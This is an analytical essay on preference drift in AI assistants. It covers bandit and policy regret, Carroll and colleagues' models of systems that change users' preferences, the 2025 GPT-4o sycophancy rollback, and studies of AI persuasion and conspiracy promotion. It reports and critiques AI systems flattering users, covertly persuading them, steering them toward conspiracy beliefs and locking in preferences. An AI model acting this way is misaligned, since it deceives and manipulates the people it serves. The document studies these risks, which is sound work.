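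Developers can test the effect of a new labelling guide by keeping a random half of the annotators on the old one. If the new guide is responsible for an alarm, the two halves should differ, and annotators using the old guide should answer as before. Gallup split its sample in a similar way in May 2006, asking half about "marriages between homosexuals" and half about marriages between same-sex couples. Support was 39% and 42%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

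A fixed panel removes changes in the mix of users if people stay in it. But of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that people who agree to take part in long studies of AI use may differ from other users, and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Kiley and Vaisey say that repeated interviews can also lead people to form firmer opinions.

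A panel of the same people also can't reveal generational replacement. Developers could survey a fresh sample of users each time they survey the panel. If the fresh samples changed and the panel didn't, new users would be a likely explanation. If both changed in the same way, existing users would probably have changed too, unless the questions or instructions had changed between surveys.

Even a reliable panel would not show why people changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. An annotator might say that they stopped reading most of the patient information, or that they now think time on the waiting list should matter most. The two explanations could fit the same choices, but only the second describes a considered change of mind.

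People's explanations may not match how they decide. In the kidney study, participants with the most consistent answers tended to describe their priorities less accurately, probably because they listed features that had little effect on their choices. A developer could check an explanation by using it to predict new choices. If an annotator says waiting time now matters most, they should usually choose the patient who has waited longer, even when the remaining features favour the other patient.

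## When the system changes what people want

Bandit theory normally assumes that drift is exogenous, meaning that the learner's actions don't cause it. A weather forecaster faces this kind of drift, because forecasts don't change the weather. An assistant that talks to the same person every day may cause some of the drift itself. If its answers make that person more trusting, less patient or fonder of flattery, part of the drift is endogenous, and today's answers affect which preferences the assistant will have to satisfy later. Low regret may then no longer indicate good performance.

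### A benchmark that ignores reactions

Suppose an assistant can give flattering or candid answers, and users trust it only if its last 20 answers were all candid. Users approve of its answers at the following rates.

| Users' attitude | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the assistant | 85% | 80% |
| Don't trust it | 50% | 45% |

Flattery is five points ahead in both rows, so an assistant that always flatters picks the best arm in every round and has zero dynamic regret. But only about 50% of users approve of its answers, and 80% would have approved if it had always been candid. Over 1,000 rounds, it gets about 300 fewer approvals than an always-candid assistant would, and dynamic regret doesn't include this loss.

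Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace this problem to the definition of regret. In their setting, the loss in each round can depend on everything the learner has done so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner's action with a different action in the same round, after the same history. Added up over all rounds, this comparison describes an impossible situation in which the environment reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner makes different ones.

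A learner can even achieve low regret by making every alternative worse. If repeating an action makes all options equally bad in the next round, regret stops growing. For example, an assistant that annoyed its users until they disapproved of every answer would accumulate no further regret, because no other answer would do better.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. This is how much more reward the learner would have earned by following another course of action, given how the environment would have reacted to it. In the example, constant flattery has a policy regret of about 300 compared with constant candour. The two kinds of regret are equal if the learner's past choices have no effect on rewards.

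### An environment that never forgets

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment, using a case in which only the first choice matters. Suppose a warm first answer makes every later answer fail, whatever its style, and a blunt one makes every later answer succeed. A learner whose first answer is warm with probability p has an expected loss of about pT over T rounds, while one that was always blunt would lose nothing.

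With two styles, every learner starts with one of them at least half the time. In some environment, starting with that style lowers later rewards, so the worst-case policy regret is at least about T/2. The learner's ordinary regret in this environment is zero, because both styles do equally well in each round. Better exploration would not help, since the harm is done before any feedback arrives.

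The theorem is about a single environment. A developer with many users can have the assistant start differently with different users and compare the results. This would reveal even permanent reactions, as long as each user's reaction is separate. But if the assistant changes the norms of a whole society, the developer has no second society to compare it with.

### Holding each choice for longer

Learning is possible when the environment's memory is short. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches longer than m. The learner plays the same arm throughout a batch, then treats the batch's average loss as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment reacts as if the learner had always played that arm.

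In the example of flattery and candour, a learner that tried one candid answer after a run of flattery would have a 45% chance of approval and might rate candour as worse. If it gave 200 candid answers in a row, approval would be 45% for the first 20 and 80% for the rest, or 76.5% on average. A batch of flattery would average about 50%, so the learner would correctly rate candour as better.

The disadvantage is that each batch provides only one observation. If an algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J ordinary rounds, the batched version has a policy regret of at most

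τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ,

where τ is the batch length. The first term comes from learning more slowly and the second from the start of each batch, when the environment is still reacting to earlier choices. For Exp3, R(J) is √(7JK log K), and a suitable batch length makes policy regret grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The table applies the formula to two arms and a million rounds, with approximately the best batch length for each m.

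| Memory of the environment, m | Batch length | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 345 | 87,000 |
| 1,000 rounds | 7,400 | 411,000 |
| 10,000 rounds | 34,500 | 903,000 |

The guarantee is useful for a memory of ten rounds, but for one of 10,000 rounds it allows the learner to lose 90% of the maximum possible reward.

Arora and colleagues extend the method to benchmarks that switch arms a limited number of times, which gives a version of tracking regret that accounts for reactions. Longer batches are better for measuring the learner's own effects, but they also make it slower to follow changes it didn't cause. A learner that keeps each style for 7,400 rounds can't respond to a change of taste until the batch ends.

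### Satiation and lasting change

Some bandit models build people's reactions into the definition of each arm. In a satiation model, an arm's reward falls when the learner repeats it and recovers when the learner chooses other arms. Suppose 80% of users approve of a joke if the previous answer contained none, but only 40% if it contained one, while 55% approve of a plain answer in either case. Joking every time gets 40% approval and never joking gets 55%, while alternating averages 67.5%. Even with policy regret, comparing the learner only with strategies that repeat a single arm would set the standard too low.

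Satiation is a mild form of endogenous change because it wears off. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it should usually count as a change in someone's reward function. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but still likes breakfast. They warn that methods for learning rewards from people's behaviour may fail to make this distinction.

A lasting change in values is closer to the environment with unlimited memory. Someone who has lost their religious faith, or come to believe in a conspiracy theory, will not usually change back after 20 ordinary conversations. Values can change again, so the memory need not be infinite, but it could last for years, and batches would then have to last for years too. The developer would also have to cause a style's lasting effect on someone in order to measure it this way.

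### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues model such changes with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same person may therefore score the same event differently after θ changes.

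Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a system with one that always does nothing. A system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states from what they would have been under inaction. This includes accidental side effects. If no possible system could change these probabilities, all drift is exogenous, as in the standard bandit problem.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The rewards per round are as follows.

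| Bob's current outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

(These are the values for an example about a personal trainer that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. One of their lists of best policies instead implies a reward of 0 for leaving the original Bob alone, but this makes no difference to when influence starts to pay.)

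Bob starts with his original outlook, so the first attempt to influence him scores −100. Every later round scores 100, because he now likes what he sees. Over H rounds, influence scores a total of 100H − 200, and doing nothing scores 10H. Influence is behind after two rounds, with 0 against 20, but it is ahead after three, with 100 against 30, and stays ahead from then on.

Dynamic regret hardly distinguishes between the two systems. One always does nothing, so Bob keeps his original outlook, inaction is the best arm in every round, and regret is zero. The other always shows conspiracy theories. Its regret is 110 in the first round, because it earns −100 instead of 10. After that, Bob is a conspiracy theorist and prefers the arm the system chooses, so total regret stays at 110. The table gives the totals after 1,000 rounds.

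| System | Reward as Bob judges it at the time | Dynamic regret | Reward by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Always shows conspiracy theories | 99,800 | 110 | −100,000 |

The second system's average dynamic regret is 0.11 per round and tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. A developer who monitored only this average would conclude that both systems served Bob well.

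Policy regret does distinguish between the two systems, but it may favour the wrong one. If Bob's outlook at the time determines the reward, the system that leaves him alone has a policy regret of 89,800, because it could have earned that much more by converting him. If his original outlook determines the reward throughout, the system that converts him has a policy regret of 110,000. Policy regret corrects the comparison between courses of action, but someone still has to choose whose judgement determines the reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice.

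Retraining on recent feedback would not expose the problem either. It helps with exogenous drift, but here the feedback would come from Bob after his conversion, when he sincerely approves. A discounting method would give little weight to his original objections, and a change detector could detect that his preferences had changed but not that the system had caused the change.

One might object that the example depends on the chosen numbers, since an original Bob who hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist could score it so low that influencing him would never be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make influence worthwhile again, with no natural place to stop. The example also depends on both versions of Bob using the same scale, so that 100 points from one can compensate for 100 lost by the other. A reward model fitted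 to comparisons gives little reason to believe that they do, since it recovers only differences between scores.

### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

An optimisation horizon is the number of future rounds a system considers when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon can make it optimal to influence a person's preferences even when the benefits are small. Their theorem concerns a finite, deterministic process with two reward functions, in which a particular action permanently replaces the first with the second. When the person's preferences at the time determine each round's reward, every optimal policy causes the change if the horizon is long enough and the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average reward without it by more than some fixed margin.

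The reason is that influence loses approvals only during the transition, while the gain continues. Suppose that changing a user's preferences loses 20 approvals during the transition and then raises approval permanently from 80% to 81%. The system recovers the lost approvals after 2,000 answers. At ten answers a day, that takes 200 days, so a system that optimises over a year has an incentive to cause the change, but one that optimises over a month does not. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem because he can return to his original outlook, but the arithmetic is similar.

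Short horizons can reduce some kinds of influence but encourage others. They can prevent a system from discovering slow forms of influence during training, and they make influence less worthwhile if the benefit comes late. But some influence has an immediate benefit. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

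A longer horizon may then make a different kind of influence worthwhile for the system, such as encouraging addictive habits. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per round, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two rounds and then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 each round after that. Influence is optimal for horizons of six to 15 rounds, but not for shorter or longer ones. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know the gains and losses from every kind of influence that the system could discover.

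When developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, the horizon can be as short as a single answer. Even then, training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information if these make annotators more likely to choose the answer.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished the next day, and by 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

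The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

A small extra signal can change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose that flattering answers score 0.1 below candid ones on the original signal, and that user ratings add 0.15 to the score of flattering answers. If the starting model uses each style half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the model at the RLHF optimum flatters in 27% of its answers without the ratings and 62% with them. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the size of its signals.

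OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the release. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust users' positive reactions. An A/B test resembles a batch because each user stays with one version for a while, but it can measure only reactions that appear before it ends.

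This episode is good evidence that ratings can reward flattery, but much weaker evidence of endogenous drift. The update was fully in place for only a few days, and OpenAI doesn't report that users' lasting preferences changed. A simpler explanation is that ratings were always a poor measure of what people wanted. A flattering answer may also improve someone's mood just before they rate it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, that would count as a change in cognitive state, but it could be over within minutes.

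OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery or notice that it has misled them. But the longer horizon could also reward flattery that makes people want more flattery. OpenAI's plans to test for sycophancy directly, and to block a release over its behaviour even when user metrics look good, are better protection against that kind of flattery. They rely on a written standard that doesn't change just because users have become used to a new model.

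### How far models can move opinions

Endogenous drift requires that a model's answers can change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3.

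The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to human writing speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. A change of opinion after such a conversation is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

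Models can affect actions as well as stated opinions. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

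If the effect faded at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months would correspond to a half-life of about three and a half months, or about 1,100 rounds for someone who gets ten answers a day. Even if we treat this half-life as the full length of the person's memory, the batch method's bound over ten years of use is about 48,000, which is larger than the total number of rounds. The effect of a single conversation is thus temporary, but it lasts too long for the theorem of Arora and colleagues to be useful for an individual user.

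*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the story of Bob. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them, and reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

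This combination is worrying because training on such ratings could favour the model that misled people. But Bob's fate was less likely in this experiment, because later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the models to provide only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Costello and colleagues had instructed the models to persuade and allowed them to lie, so the study doesn't show that training on ratings would produce this behaviour by itself.

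### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in persuasion experiments agree to discuss a particular topic, whereas most conversations with an assistant are about something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more realistic form of influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

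- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

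The covert effect may have been small because the policy rarely came up, rather than because the arguments were weak. It may even have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce it.

One point in eight weeks would still be fast compared with most changes in public opinion. At that rate, opinion would move 6.5 points a year, nearly four times the average annual rise in US support for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2022. The experiment doesn't show that the change would continue, and the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed is a reason for doubt. The effects of repeated arguments might accumulate, or they might only replace what people forget, and the difference matters a great deal for a system that someone uses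 for ten years.

The experiment also shows how to separate endogenous from exogenous drift. News about the economy could change everyone's opinion during the eight weeks, but because users were randomly assigned, it should affect all three groups alike, so a difference between the groups is the chatbot's effect. Developers could use the same method to investigate a change detector's alarm by keeping a random group of users on an older model. If preferences changed equally in both groups, the new model probably did not cause the change.

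### From opinions to values

None of this research follows the whole path from user feedback to a lasting change in values. The persuasion experiments used models that researchers had instructed to persuade. In OpenAI's case, training on feedback changed the model, but nobody measured the effect on users' values. An opinion about one economic policy is also easier to change than a moral principle that supports many opinions, so a shift of several points on a policy question may leave the person's values unchanged.

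Influence is even harder to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence so far that AI's success in persuasion studies carries over to the real world. This is a reason not to assume that large effects are already happening. But a slow change in most users would be hard to notice without a comparison group, especially if nobody was trying to persuade them of anything in particular.

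Mitchell and colleagues explain why good evidence is scarce. Controlled studies of chatbot users typically last only weeks. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods, but companies own most of them, and they cannot show on their own whether the chatbot caused a change. Simulated users are cheaper and safer to study, but their behaviour becomes less realistic over long periods.

A more direct test would randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant, one trained with their ratings and one without, and measure their values for a year or more. Both groups would then use the same version for several months to show whether any difference lasted. If opinion on a question is evenly divided, a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. A company with millions of users could recruit that many, but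 few academic researchers could.

Even this trial would measure only the effect of training an assistant on ratings, because everyone in it would be using an assistant. To estimate how values would have developed without one, researchers would need a third group that used no assistant, but its members could easily use a competitor's. They would also talk to people who use one. If new attitudes spread from users to their friends, the groups would become more alike, and the trial would underestimate how much the assistant had changed what people want.

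## Which moment's preferences should count

Dynamic regret scores every answer by the preferences people hold when they receive it. Defining success this way is a moral choice, and other definitions involve different choices. In the earlier example, approval starts at 80% for warm answers and 20% for blunt ones, then reverses after 500 of the 1,000 rounds. The table gives the expected approvals for three assistants in that example, depending on whose preferences are used to score the answers.

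| Assistant | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 500 | 800 | 200 |
| Switches halfway | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Always blunt | 500 | 200 | 800 |

Each assistant is the best in one column. Dynamic regret scores each round by users' preferences at the time, while a developer who collects labels once and never updates them scores every round by users' preferences at the start. Static regret also uses the preferences of the time, but compares the learner only with assistants that never switch. If users preferred warmth for 600 rounds and bluntness for 400, the benchmark would be an assistant that was warm throughout, because the preference for warmth lasted longer.

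Current preferences are clearly the right ones to use for tone, since nobody benefits from warm answers merely because they used to like them. The choice is harder when one preference is about another, as when Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. Most of them differ in which preferences score each round.

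| Objective | Preferences that count | Reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has in each round | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Changing the person doesn't change the scoring | Can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable later |
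| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves room for people to develop | Can't aim for anything better than natural development, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained | Those at the time, provided that the system doesn't alter how they develop | Excludes influence altogether | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those at the time, looking only one step ahead | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
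| Privileged | One set that the developers consider correct | If one set is right, the system should follow it | Someone has to identify the right set |
| Better-for-every-self | Every set the person could come to hold | No version of the person loses by its own standards | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, requires every version of the person to rate the system at least as highly as one that does nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the developer picks one that can't be made better for any version of the person without being made worse for another.

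Dynamic regret and the real-time objective use the same preferences to score each round, but the real-time objective also rewards a system for moving people to preferences that are easier to satisfy. This can favor the wrong action even when every version of a person agrees on what to do. Suppose a user scores candid answers at 10 and flattering ones at 9, and one flattering answer permanently makes the user more generous, raising the scores to 100 and 99. Both versions of the user would want candid answers throughout. But under the real-time objective, ten candid answers earn 100 points, while one flattering answer followed by nine candid ones earns 909.

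Often no course of action is best by the standards of every version of the person, which makes the situation normatively ambiguous. Bob, for example, would originally want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. The definition includes any preferences the system could produce, however strange, so a system that can change people in more ways makes more questions ambiguous.

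### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it −10 per round for as long as the assistant kept him at it.

A system that optimises the initial, natural-shift or myopic objective makes Derek a poet. One that optimises the final objective keeps him writing until the last round and then stops encouraging him, so that he gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition and approves in retrospect of a life he hated at the time. One that optimises the real-time objective leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. Apart from the privileged objective, whose result depends on which preferences the developers choose, only the constrained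 and better-for-every-self objectives leave both men alone, and they do so through inaction.

Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to make Derek a poet, though they accept that readers may disagree. Disagreeing is reasonable because Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness, so later unhappiness doesn't show that the ambition was a mistake. If an assistant leaves him alone, he avoids a life he would dislike but doesn't become the poet he most wanted to be.

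A third case suggests that no formula can settle such questions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. Her rewards and the effects of the system's actions are numerically the same as in Bob's case, so each general objective treats the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone.

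The model omits relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on this incomplete description, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything morally relevant and express it as rewards. If they are right, developers have to make some of these judgements themselves.

### Lock-in and fixed commitments

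A system that serves someone's initial preferences may have an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the developers measured his preferences, the initial objective would reward the system for keeping him that way. If he recovered by chance, the system would try to convert him back. Retraining on his new labels might not help, as in the case of Bob's conversion.

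A system can also lock in preferences by withholding experience. Carroll and colleagues describe a simulated kitchen in which a robot helps someone who initially enjoys only delivering finished soups. People in this kitchen come to enjoy whatever job they do, so putting a single onion in a pot would make the person enjoy that job too. A robot that maximises the initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block access to the onions, even when using one would improve the score.

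People sometimes want an earlier choice to bind them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants at 1pm to spend five minutes on social media. They know that by 1:05 they will want to stay for half an hour, and that by 1:31 they will wish they had stopped after five minutes. An assistant that followed their 1:05 preference would let them stay for the half hour, which they rank last at both 1pm and 1:31, so an app that logs them off after five minutes serves them better.

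Extending this to a whole life would be a mistake. Pettigrew points out that someone who always had to follow the plan they first thought best could never act on new preferences. The same is true of societies. A permanent commitment to the majority view of 1996 would have kept an assistant opposed to same-sex marriage long after most Americans came to support it.

A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise for commitments that protect only the user. Alice could lift her ban on fast food only with a day's notice. Most cravings would pass in that time, but a settled change of mind would last. A waiting period would not suit a refusal to help with dangerous requests, because the refusal protects other people. A user's change of mind, however sincere or lasting, is no reason to lift it.

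### Current preferences

The argument for following current preferences is that they belong to the person who has to live with the answer. Many theories of autonomy also imply that removing someone's options makes them less autonomous. On these theories, Alice's earlier self restricts the freedom of her later self, even if her life as a whole remains her own.

An AI system may have produced the preferences it now follows. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone committed to not being a parent adopt a child. The new parent comes to love the child so much that they are glad of the manipulation when they learn of it. Their current preferences support what the government did, but the manipulation still seems incompatible with their autonomy.

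Requiring people to endorse their own preferences doesn't settle which moment's preferences should count, because they have to endorse them at a particular time. If they only need to endorse a preference while they have it, an addict may count as autonomous. If they must have endorsed it beforehand, someone who freely adopts a child and unexpectedly comes to prefer family life may not.

A current request can also conflict with a longer-term interest even without manipulation. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) warns that instant help from an AI companion may satisfy people's need for competence only superficially. A student who asks an assistant to write their essays gets what they asked for but may learn very little.

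### Considered preferences

A developer could instead serve the preferences that people would have if they were better informed, calmer and less biased. This would respect what people care about without acting on every impulse or false belief. However, nobody can observe such preferences. According to Carroll and colleagues, earlier work shows that people's behaviour is not enough, in general, to work out both what they want and how they are biased. For example, a chess player who makes bad moves could be trying to win or trying to lose. To rule out the second explanation, the developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

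People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and would benefit in retirement from paying £200. The person prefers £140 because they care much less about their retired self than about their present one. Their idealised self would choose £200 if caring less is a bias, but might stay with £140 if it is part of what they value.

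One could ask people which preferences they would like to have, but the answer tends to change along with their preferences. Someone content without children may want to keep valuing free time, while a contented parent may want to keep putting their child first.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how a system may change people. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that people's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their preferences at the end, stay below a set level. This would rule out a lot of influence that people later regret. But the converted Bob has no regrets, so this limit alone wouldn't protect him.

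Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They prefer to resolve such conflicts by adjusting people's choices to fit their deeper commitments. However, their measure counts only the amount of conflict, so an assistant could also reduce conflict by persuading a dieter to stop caring about health.

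### Averaging a person's selves

The better-for-every-self objective seems to remove the need to choose between someone's earlier and later preferences. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend inaction in practice. It can also be too permissive, though this problem is less obvious.

In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Each version of Charlie rates this at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing, so it passes the test. But the score Charlie gives each round as he lives it falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

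Pettigrew finds the same problem in a human decision. Someone values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If they adopt a child, those values will fall to 12 and 8. They prefer adoption both before and after, yet adopting leaves them with a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have valued at 120.

His solution is to average the values placed on each outcome by the selves the person would have if it happened. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than 120. With the same weights, Bob's conversion scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50 per round, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Averaging therefore protects Bob without ruling out all influence.

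However, the results depend on the weights and on scores being comparable between selves. If the converted Bob scored conspiracy theories at 1,000 instead of 100, the average would favour converting him. Pettigrew also considers a person who currently values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. A weight of only 4% on the future self would favour adoption. He agrees that a government could then legitimately nudge this person to adopt, which many people would find hard to accept.

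He allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and more weight to selves they identify with. Developers discount old labels for a different reason, which is that a label from five years ago is weak evidence of what someone wants now. The discount factor with the lowest regret therefore doesn't determine whether that person's earlier self still has a claim on the assistant.

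### How a preference came about

*Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the right target depends on why a preference changed. An assistant should follow new values that a person has adopted after reflection, but ignore a change that comes from fatigue or inattention. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

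Suppose two people become vegetarians after talking to an assistant. The first hears the main arguments on both sides and could have dropped the subject at any time. The assistant deceives the second about the evidence and keeps returning to the subject. Both now prefer vegetarian recipes and give identical preference labels. A developer who thinks only the first person's change was legitimate needs a record of the conversations, as well as the labels, to tell the two cases apart.

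The strongest objection is that people disagree about which influences are legitimate, just as they disagree about values. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change attitudes to smoking. Few people consent in advance to their moral education. A fair process can also lead to bad values, since someone may reason freely from accurate information and still conclude that cruelty is acceptable.

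*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses "legitimate" in a different sense, requiring that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values used to align it. This gives them a say, but their endorsement is less reassuring if the model has already influenced it. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people before deployment which kinds of influence they would accept. The answers would still be incomplete, because people can't foresee every way a system might change them.

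### Progress and decline

A legitimate change is not necessarily an improvement, and the mathematics of tracking has no term for improvement. If approval of answers that defend a minority's rights rises from 30% to 70%, the change uses 0.4 of the variation budget. A fall from 70% to 30% uses the same amount, because the budget adds up the sizes of changes regardless of direction. Reversing the order of a whole history would also leave the number of breakpoints and the number of changes in the best arm the same.

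A good tracking algorithm therefore follows a society's preferences toward persecution as readily as away from it. If it followed the decline perfectly, its dynamic regret would be zero. The theorems cover only how closely a learner can follow a target, so it isn't a flaw in them that they leave out whether the target is worth following.

Developers could make the learner asymmetric, for example by requiring more evidence to weaken a protection than to strengthen one. But this is useful only if they make sound moral judgements about what counts as a protection. People have defended censorship and bans on gay relationships as protections of public morals, and an assistant designed on that view would have been slow to abandon them.

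### Irreversible harm

Even if everyone agreed on whose preferences to use, cumulative regret would leave out some of what matters. One answer can add at most 1 to regret, so advice that leads someone to take a fatal dose of medicine may count no more than an overly cheerful remark.

Stretching the scale so that 1 represents a death doesn't help, because the earlier worst-case figure of about 10,000 over a million rounds could then mean losses equivalent to 10,000 deaths.

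Safe bandit algorithms deal with harm separately from reward. A typical version chooses an arm only if the arm's rate of harm is, with high confidence, below a limit. It starts with arms already known to be safe and uses their results to estimate the harm from similar ones. This can work for quantities that change smoothly, such as a dose, but it is much less useful for rare disasters. Without other information, it takes about 30,000 harmless trials to establish with 95% confidence that an answer causes harm less than once in 10,000 uses.

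Drift makes this worse, because old evidence of safety may no longer apply. Even if a learner used the same answer throughout the 370-round window in the earlier drift example and saw no harm, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the answer's rate of harm was below about 0.8%. The safe bandit can't learn by trial and error to rule out an answer that causes irreversible harm, so developers need to rule it out before the first trial, using medical knowledge, testing or simulation. The bandit can then enforce that decision.

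### Who bears the losses

Exploration also means that some people receive a worse answer. Conservative bandit algorithms limit this loss by guaranteeing a share of the reward a familiar default would have earned. Suppose developers require total approval to be at least 95% of the default's expected total at all times. If an untested answer might earn no approval, the learner can use it in at most one round in 20.

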